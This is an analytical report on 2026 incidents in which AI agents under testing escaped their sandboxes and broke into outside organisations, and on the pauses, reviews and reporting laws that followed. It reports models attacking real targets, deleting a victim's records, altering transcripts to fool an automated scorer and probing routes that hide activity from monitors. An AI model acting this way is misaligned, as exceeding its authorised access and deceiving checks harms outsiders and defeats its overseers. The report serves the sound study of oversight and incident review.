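The hearing was more open than the review, and members of the opposition could question OpenAI directly. But the committee was conducting a wider inquiry into AI, so it was not set up to reconstruct one company's decisions day by day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and that an opposition member asked Kwon for a 60-second pitch on the benefits of AI. A longer session with the people who found the breach in August would have been more useful for judging the response.

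The Australian Federal Police told the wider inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. A police investigation might have produced more evidence of what the company knew.

The tabled documents are the best evidence of how officials acted because the officials wrote the messages in them before knowing how the public would react. The documents also contain facts that make the government look bad, including the nine-day wait. But Gallagher is responsible for Services Australia, so her control over the release was another possible conflict of interest. A full review would need the agency's complete records and interviews with the officials involved. It would also need OpenAI's messages from the 30 days before its email, which could show who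 decided to wait and whether anyone argued for an earlier warning.

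## Breaches during outside testing, and the pauses that followed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, other developers learned that their own models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Most of those tests involved Irregular, an Israeli firm that builds simulated networks for models to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, had an incident in one of its own tests that month.

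| Case | Who ran the test | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three victims | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | As above | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September |
| Google, three victims | Irregular | May | Irregular, which told Google in July | 18 September |
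| AISI | AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July | 4 August |

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that by the end of August, Meta had disclosed a breach of one company during an Irregular test and OpenAI had acknowledged something similar. The article doesn't date either breach or identify who found it, so it can't be used to judge how quickly Meta and OpenAI responded.

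### Anthropic's search

Anthropic moved quickly once it began reviewing transcripts. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by Friday. They contacted Irregular and the victims on Monday. That three-day gap is far better than the 30 days OpenAI took in the Medicare case, but one of the victims had lost credentials, and a short warning on Friday would have taken very little effort.

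The longer delay came before the search. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to the company, Congressman Greg Casar argued that it had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar (2026)). Anthropic has largely conceded this. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

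The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed another set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents. Preparing for the outside review was therefore useful even before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

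It is unclear how long Anthropic waited to disclose the fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also puts the discovery in August, but the company's 31 August post about its response to the incidents mentions only the first three. Perhaps staff had only just found the fourth, or were still contacting the victims. A reviewer would need the exact date, especially because Casar asked two days after the post whether the company could confirm that there were only three.

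Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and repeatedly wrote that they believed it. By September it had re-run parts of the transcripts with edited evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, barely changed its behavior when the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. It also disclosed that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account had left out.

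This was a much better correction than Microsoft's in 2024, because Anthropic withdrew its claim openly, within six weeks and before its investigation was complete. The correction also affects which response would be proportionate. If the only fault was an open internet connection, closing it was enough, but if the models were willing to harm outsiders to finish a task, the company also had to look at how it trained them.

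### Google's silence

Google confirmed its incidents only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. *ИИ "Джемини" е проникнал в 3 компании при тестове за сигурност*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Irregular had told Google in July. Google had therefore known about the incidents for at least seven weeks before confirming them.

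Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives Google's reasons. The company said that nobody had been harmed and that its model, Gemini, had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real system, so Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment. It also said that the victims had been told. Warning them was the most urgent duty, and a company need not publish every minor intrusion.

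But Google's second reason is weaker than it looks. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran that transcript from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the company thought the original stop might have been luck. Google would need a similar experiment before treating three stops as evidence of reliable behaviour. Other developers and testers could also have used the news in July to check their own arrangements.

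### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI responded fastest. Its *Incident Report* describes an alert on the morning of 28 July about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, a broad measure but one that was easy to reverse. AISI published its findings a week later.

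The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI found no resulting harm, although it admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

AISI's preparation deserves more criticism. Unlike Anthropic's staff, AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they had switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had a public warning four days before the first unauthorised actions in its test, when OpenAI announced on 21 July that models under test had attacked an outside company.

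Four days is a short time to redesign a test, but AISI could have added a sentence or two telling the agents to leave outsiders alone, or paused the runs until somebody could watch them live. Either way, it could have kept the internet access it considered necessary for a realistic result.

Anthropic's halt of 23 July evidently did not cover this test, even though most of the unauthorised actions came from an Anthropic model. The company later said the external part of the halt covered unreleased models. If Mythos 5 counted as released, AISI was free to keep testing it without safeguards while Anthropic investigated what the same model had done in another test.

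### When the testers need reviewing

Irregular and AISI had been involved in tests that went wrong, so neither could review those tests independently. Organisations that specialise in testing models would normally be good candidates to review an incident like this, because they know the technology and already have a way of working with the developers.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that it had built the main test involved. Its engineers had invented a company for the models to attack and failed to notice that a real website used the same name. Irregular also said that unintended internet access had let models act in the real world. It did not say how many incidents there had been.

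The Record quoted three specialists who criticised the post. One of them, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, saw "a lot of marketing spin" in it. He pointed out that it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way to check them. He also objected that Irregular treated incidents with a shared cause as one incident. A reviewer should count each victim, because each needed a separate warning.

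Irregular had some good reasons for caution. Its customers are competing AI companies that expect confidentiality, and its audit was not finished. The breaches were also hard to spot among the authorised attacks, since they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it could have published the total number of breaches without naming any customers.

Irregular said it had timed its August post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google, which it had told about the May incidents in July, made no public comment until September. Irregular may not have considered Google relevant to the incident it was describing, but readers in August could not have known that a fourth developer was involved.

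Anthropic carried out its July review with Irregular, which was sensible for finding victims quickly but poorly suited to deciding who was at fault. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, while Irregular called it unintentional. In these accounts, neither company said which of them was supposed to close it. Anthropic did say it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible, which is generous and useful but doesn't establish which company was responsible.

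AISI's self-review was easier to check because it gave times, named the models and counted the actions. As a public body, AISI had no customers to protect, but it did have a reputation. It said it intended to have METR review the incident, although the two had not agreed on the scope.

That leaves METR reviewing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. None of the breaches described here happened in METR's own tests, so it avoids the most direct conflict of interest. But it is one small nonprofit, and the companies it reviews give it access to their models and free use of them, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

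The terms of two of METR's other reviews of Anthropic differed considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR had the right to disclose that it had been redacted, and did so.

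Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for redacting research methods, but it would be a bad reason to redact a review of an incident response, because competitors gain almost nothing from learning when an employee saw an alert or who approved a restart.

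The terms of METR's investigation into the four Claude incidents look better than those it had at OpenAI. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigation's value for judging the response will depend on whether METR can also assess the staff's decisions.

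### The pauses and their conditions

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work after the incidents. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| What stopped | For how long | What had to happen before it restarted | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From 23 July; internal tests only briefly | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and commitments from outside testers | By 31 August |
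| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | A monitor able to block actions; a manual check for some environments | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | By 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence that models behaved as intended | 28 August |
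| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Repairs after a search for weaknesses | 1 October |

The details of the first two come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The post also describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This began in early April, before anyone had found the incidents, as a precaution against growing risks in general. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic says the effort overlooked tests, particularly those run with outside partners.

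### Whether Anthropic's pauses fitted the risk

Stopping the cybersecurity tests was a proportionate response to a specific risk. Staff had just found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and they did not yet know how many tests had the same fault. Halting only the tests in Irregular's environments would have required them to know that no other environments had the fault. Anthropic restarted its internal tests first. It was right not to wait too long because, like OpenAI, it relies on these tests when choosing safeguards.

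Although the breaches had happened in tests, Anthropic also paused training because it suspects that faulty training environments teach models to cheat, and that models which learn to cheat become more willing to do harm to finish a task. To check this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more so than any of the company's ordinary models.

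The company also knew that some of its environments were faulty. In April it had frozen all changes to its environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. So the risk was real, and the pause was fairly narrow, since it covered only the higher-risk environments and only unreleased models. Monitors alone would not have been enough, because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed their warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

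The pauses do not seem to have slowed Anthropic much. The company has not quantified their effect, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. This doesn't count against the pauses as a way to repair faulty environments, but it makes them poor evidence that the company was slowing down.

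Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have checked that it had met its conditions before it restarted. In Anthropic's own checks, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but a second kind, which examines transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. To its credit, Anthropic published that failure, but like OpenAI, it was testing its monitors mainly on incidents it already understood.

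### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and Astra, a new model that might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

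Each reason for pausing implies a different condition for restarting. If OpenAI paused because its isolation was leaky, it could restart after repairing it. If it paused because of how capable the next models would be, it also needed evidence about how those models would behave.

OpenAI did use narrower steps, reviewing its research work item by item, allowing some to resume under new controls and giving priority to safety research. The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks was a modest delay, given that OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company and that Astra was more capable than the GPT-5.6 models.

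The cost is uncertain. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation of the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Neither figure measures what the company lost by pausing.

The restart of the largest run is harder to assess. On 18 August OpenAI wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs before restarting it, and the restart came ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but it does not report what the smaller runs had shown. It does report an encouraging simulation in which Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of cases.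 This result is evidence about Astra, but the restarted run was for later versions.

OpenAI set the requirements, decided that it had met them, and told the public four days after the restart. In those ten days, an outside reviewer could have checked the requirements against the training environment, or at least confirmed that the promised evidence existed.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the 28 August restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of all its frontier models. The incident shows that the new requirements had left a gap, but it does not prove that the restart was unreasonable.

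OpenAI could have stopped only one run and corrected one error. It had done roughly that in July, when it fixed a flaw and restarted its tests within two days, and agents got back on the internet almost at once. That gave the company good reason to think there were other gaps. Stopping everything for 11 days to look for them was proportionate, and it was OpenAI's best decision during the summer's incidents.

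OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several ways out, including routes to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This careful wording leaves open the possibility of a route that takes more effort. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, in which models are trained and tested in offline environments.

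OpenAI again judged its own repairs. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not have questioned the decision beforehand. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring but had not verified the repairs. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

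Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was OpenAI's most closely targeted decision, because it held back only the model with the fault.

### Too small, or unnecessary

Casar thought Anthropic was not taking the incidents seriously enough. He asked whether it would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished its review. Waiting for METR would have given an outsider real influence over the restart, which none of the actual pauses did. But METR's review might take months and mostly concerns older models, so a short outside check of the new controls might be a better condition for restarting.

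Ajeya Cotra of METR doubted that better isolation would be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called it a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be more capable in six months. She wanted rules that apply to every developer. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) went further after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that the labs could choose to stop, and that continuing at the current pace would probably end very badly.

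Anthropic, however, suggested in August that it did not need to pause as OpenAI had. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. Irregular thought that applying existing safeguards properly would prevent most incidents of this kind, which implies that developers could fix their tests and keep training. Google's published response was similarly limited to warning the victims and changing its testing process with Irregular.

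Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed the wider slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September. Their objection to slowing the industry is weaker against a company that stops for 11 days to find out how its agents are escaping. The critics who wanted more were also mostly asking for something other than repairs. The pauses were about the right size for repairs but did very little to slow AI development.

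Whether repairs are enough depends largely on how the models behave when isolation fails. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The 30% figure may overstate what the newer models would do to a real target, because they acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while acting against a real target.

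## Rules for AI: reporting deadlines, reviewers and the size of a review

OpenAI and Google each chose when to disclose their incidents. OpenAI waited 30 days before warning Services Australia, and Google waited at least seven weeks before confirming publicly that its model had broken into three companies. Lawmakers have started to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but have done much less about who should examine an incident afterwards, or how thoroughly.

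### When a developer must report

California and New York have laws for developers of "frontier" models, the ones trained with the most computing power. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert.

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do so.

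| Rule | What counts as an incident | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model, or from losing control of it; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; an authority such as the police if danger is imminent | None required |
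| RAISE Act | Much the same | When the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident happened | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | None required, but the office can ask for follow-up reports |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | The provider must investigate |
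| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer must analyse the root cause |

The two American definitions are narrow. If someone steals a frontier model, the developer has to report it only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

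It is therefore doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The agents injured nobody, and in the cases that outside investigators examined, agents had altered their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A lawyer could argue that getting around the sandbox itself deceived the developer, but a good reporting rule should make clear whether a company must report an incident this large.

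### One late discovery under each rule

In an invented case, an AI company runs an internal test on 1 March 2027, using a model that it also sells in Europe and the United States. An agent gets into another organisation's server, reads some unimportant files and leaves. The company finds the breach eight weeks later, on 26 April. The table includes two bills that Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Does the clock start on 26 April? | Report due | Days since the breach |
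|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived the company in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe | 11 May | 71 |
| RAISE Act | As above | 29 April | 59 |
| Article 73 | No, because the agent is not a high-risk system and did no serious harm | None | |
| EU code | Yes, if the breach counts as serious and the company has signed the code | 1 May | 61 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Yes, if the government has designated the model and the agent tried to evade human oversight | 3 May | 63 |
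| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No, because the breach happened in a test | None | |

The first of the bills would give developers seven days after discovering an incident to report it to the Commerce Department. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that they could file an incomplete report and supplement it later, which would suit a company that wants to keep checking its facts.

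The Kill Switch Act would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's sponsors introduced it. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). That wording would also exclude the breaches during tests by Anthropic, Irregular and AISI. Developers do need some exemption, since some tests require a model to attack a dummy target, but it should end once the model reaches a real outsider.

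None of the deadlines in the table would start running until the company discovered the breach, eight weeks after it happened. Starting them at the breach would not help. California State Assembly staff, in an analysis of SB 53, described its deadline as 15 days from the incident. On that reading, the company would have missed its deadline on 16 March, almost six weeks before it knew about the breach. In the text of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces, the period starts at discovery. This is fairer, but a company that never searches its logs would have nothing to report. A separate duty to monitor or search would have to address that.

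"Discovery" is also ambiguous. If a monitor flags the agent on 26 April and staff take two weeks to confirm the breach, the company could date its discovery to either event. New York's wording is stricter because a reasonable belief is enough to start the deadline. If the Medicare breach had fallen within the definition, OpenAI could hardly have spent 30 days validating it under such a 72-hour rule.

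The reports also go to governments, and none of the four existing rules in the first table requires the developer to warn the owner of the server. Other laws may require it, for example if the files contain personal data. The owner usually needs the information most urgently, and a regulator that receives it in confidence may not pass it on quickly.

### What happens to a report

A duty to report an incident doesn't mean that anyone will review it. The California Legislature requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. The account must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but be unable to judge how any company handled one.

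New York's form will collect very little about the response. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it must include the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company does not have to state on the form when it first saw a warning, who decided what to do, or when it contained the problem. However, PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* notes that the new office can also require follow-ups after an incident. The office could use this power to ask for a full timeline and the reasons for the main decisions, without a new law.

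The European rules go further, but they leave the investigation to the company. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate the incident and assess the risk. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Developers that follow the code update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These investigations are mainly about causes, so a company could explain exactly why its agent entered a server without asking whether staff should have acted on an earlier alert.

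Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring outside audits. A draft of SB 53 before the California State Assembly in July 2025 would have required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a similar requirement in New York's original bill. Neither final law requires audits, although Illinois has pursued an audit requirement in SB 315.

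Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety plan. They might confirm, for example, that the on-call staff have written authority to stop a test. But they would not normally determine whether the staff used that authority sensibly during a particular incident, unless the audit's terms included it.

### Who would do the reviewing

Several American proposals would give outsiders a larger part.

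| Proposal | Who would examine incidents | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT CAUSE Act, November 2026 | A National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA | Can recommend changes; no enforcement and no findings of liability |
| Senator Ed Markey's bill, September 2026 | A five-member independent board | Subpoenas and public reports; no findings of fault |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Qualified testers and auditors | Developers would have to give them the access they need |
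| Open letter by 400 scientists, October 2026 | A new body that sets standards for isolating models | Would register major incidents and make them public |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Yearly audits of large developers, with continuing checks on the largest |

The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties. The board would need a majority vote to open a review and would publish its criteria for choosing incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Published criteria would address one complaint about the Cyber Safety Review Board, which never adequately explained why it did not review SolarWinds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill would also set rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information. Neither account mentions a subpoena power or who would choose the members, and the board's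 strength depends heavily on both.

Its place within CISA is a weakness, as it was for the old board. A board whose job is to find root causes might also treat the response to an incident as secondary.

Markey's bill is stronger on both points. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the president would appoint the board's five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and that no more than three could belong to one party. The board would also examine near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* lists breakdowns in incident response among the subjects the board would examine, so such a board could have examined the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

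The board might still have lacked authority over the Hugging Face break-in. Johnson describes its remit as attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and a website for sharing AI models is not clearly one or the other. ExecutiveGov describes a slightly broader remit that includes other systems but gives priority to infrastructure. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the remit to any case in which a developer's own agent enters an outsider's system.

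Cantwell's plan is a framework rather than a bill. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to report any loss of control over an autonomous agent and to let qualified testers and auditors investigate serious incidents. These requirements would have covered most of the summer's breaches. It is less clear who would choose and pay the investigators.

The scientists' letter has signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, the signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that developers should at first keep frontier models off outside networks. A public register would help reviewers find earlier warnings at other companies. But a body that sets isolation standards would have a stake in how failures of those standards were presented. Aviation separates the accident investigator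 from the regulator for this reason.

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain a licensed organisation for continuing checks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that this would cover roughly five companies. A verifier already inside the company could start work the day after an incident, without negotiating access. But it would depend on the company for its income and might have approved the controls that failed. It would therefore be more useful as a source of evidence than as the final judge.

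The bill could also affect the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting and audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that a later outline by one of the bill's sponsors would keep state rules that protect the public better.

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats controlling both chambers. Most of these proposals will lapse if they have not passed by then, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

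### How other fields choose the size of a review

A board with subpoena power could not investigate every incident in depth. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. Regulators of nuclear plants and hospitals have for decades had to choose which incidents to investigate in depth, and they use quite different methods.

Under Management Directive 8.3, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first check whether an event meets any of several criteria, such as the loss of a safety function, a serious design flaw or a repeated failure. If it does, an analyst estimates the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what had failed and what still worked.

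| Estimated chance of core damage | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No extra inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | None, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A special inspection or an augmented inspection team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | An augmented inspection team or an incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | An incident investigation team |

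Suppose a pump fails but two backups remain, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If those failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If one backup was already out of service, the chance is 1 in 100, which calls for the largest type of review even though the reactor was not damaged. The ranges overlap so that managers can consider factors the calculation leaves out.

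Reviewers are also more independent when the estimated risk is higher. A regional office normally carries out a special inspection. As far as practicable, the members of an incident investigation team should have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant. They can also examine the regulator's own conduct.

The method partly protects the choice of review from outcome bias. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent an augmented inspection team even though no accident had happened. The calculation can still go wrong if failures that look unrelated have a common cause, as they did at Fukushima, where a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

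English hospitals used to investigate every incident that met a definition of "serious". NHS England replaced that system in 2022 with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which focuses effort where staff are likely to learn something. Each organisation studies its past incidents and complaints, then publishes a plan for which events it will examine and how. The methods range from a short meeting of the staff involved to a full investigation. Some events, including deaths probably due to problems in care, always need a full investigation.

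Under this approach, a hospital that already understands why patients fall on one ward can spend its time preventing falls instead of writing another report about them. The danger is that an organisation may decide it has nothing to learn about an embarrassing subject. Local health authorities limit this freedom by helping to agree the plans, but the organisation under review still makes the initial choice.

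### What an AI regulator could measure

AI has no settled equivalent of core damage, and nobody has decades of failure rates for sandboxes. But developers can sometimes re-run an incident from an earlier point, as Anthropic did. A regulator could use similar tests to estimate

chance of serious harm = share of re-runs in which the agent attempts it × chance that the remaining defences fail

In the invented case, suppose the company re-runs the agent 200 times from the moment it enters the server, and the agent tries to copy private records in 20 of those runs. If the server's other defences would have stopped half of those attempts, the chance of serious harm was about 5%, though with so few re-runs the true figure could easily be 3% or 7%. A risk that high justifies more than an internal note, even though the agent read nothing important during the incident.

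The thresholds would have to differ from the nuclear ones because stealing records is much less harmful than melting a reactor core. The estimate could also be badly wrong, as the FAA's assumption about pilots was. A model may behave differently if it picks up signs that it is in a simulation. The developer may have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face case, and only the server's owner may know what its defences would have stopped.

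A regulator should therefore begin with facts that it can check within a day or two:

- whether the agent entered an outsider's system, took credentials or changed records
- whether it tried to avoid its developer's monitoring
- how long the breach went unnoticed
- whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before
- whether staff restarted the work before they understood the problem

The last three are mainly about the response, which suggests deciding the size of the response review separately from that of the cause investigation. In the invented case, engineers might explain in an afternoon how the agent got in, but it could take weeks to find out why nobody noticed for eight weeks. An agent that does something new and strange but is stopped within minutes would need a long technical study and only a brief look at the responders.

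The English approach would help with many similar cases. If one flawed test led to 40 breaches, reviewers could investigate the shared cause once, while still making sure every victim had received a warning. They should also examine a few alerts that came to nothing, for comparison.

### The records a reviewer would need

A review of any size depends on the evidence the company has kept. In their 2025 paper on incident analysis for AI agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort possible causes into three groups that each require different evidence. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as hidden instructions on a web page. Cognitive factors are faults in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

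For the breach of 1 March, the system factors might include training that had rewarded cheating, so an investigator would need the training documents and access to the model. An unlocked server would be a contextual factor, which an investigator could find from the logs and details of the agent's tools. If the agent mistook the server for part of the test, that would be a cognitive factor, and the best evidence would be its written reasoning. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such material because much of it is private or commercially sensitive. The researchers therefore distinguish what a company should put in its incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request.

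The framework is a good basis for finding causes. For a response review, a company would also have to keep its alert histories, staff messages, approvals and any notes responders made at the time about their reasons.

Developers also need to keep logs for longer than it takes to notice an incident. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the record of 1 March by the end of that month, almost four weeks before anyone looked for it. Under the EU code, developers should keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this covers what they gather in order to report an incident, so it doesn't help if they have already deleted the logs.

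Keeping everything would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise would be to keep complete logs for at least six months when agents have internet access or permission to attack a target, and smaller samples for other work. The Cyber Safety Review Board chose the same minimum for cloud providers, and six months would have been long enough for the Medicare breach.

### The case against a standing board

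Cost is probably the weakest objection. The Cyber Safety Review Board's budget was tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. A board that examined AI incidents properly would need more, since the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone probably cost more than that budget. Congress could require the developer to pay for computing while the board directed the work. Reviews of staff decisions would cost much less because they rely mostly on interviews and messages.

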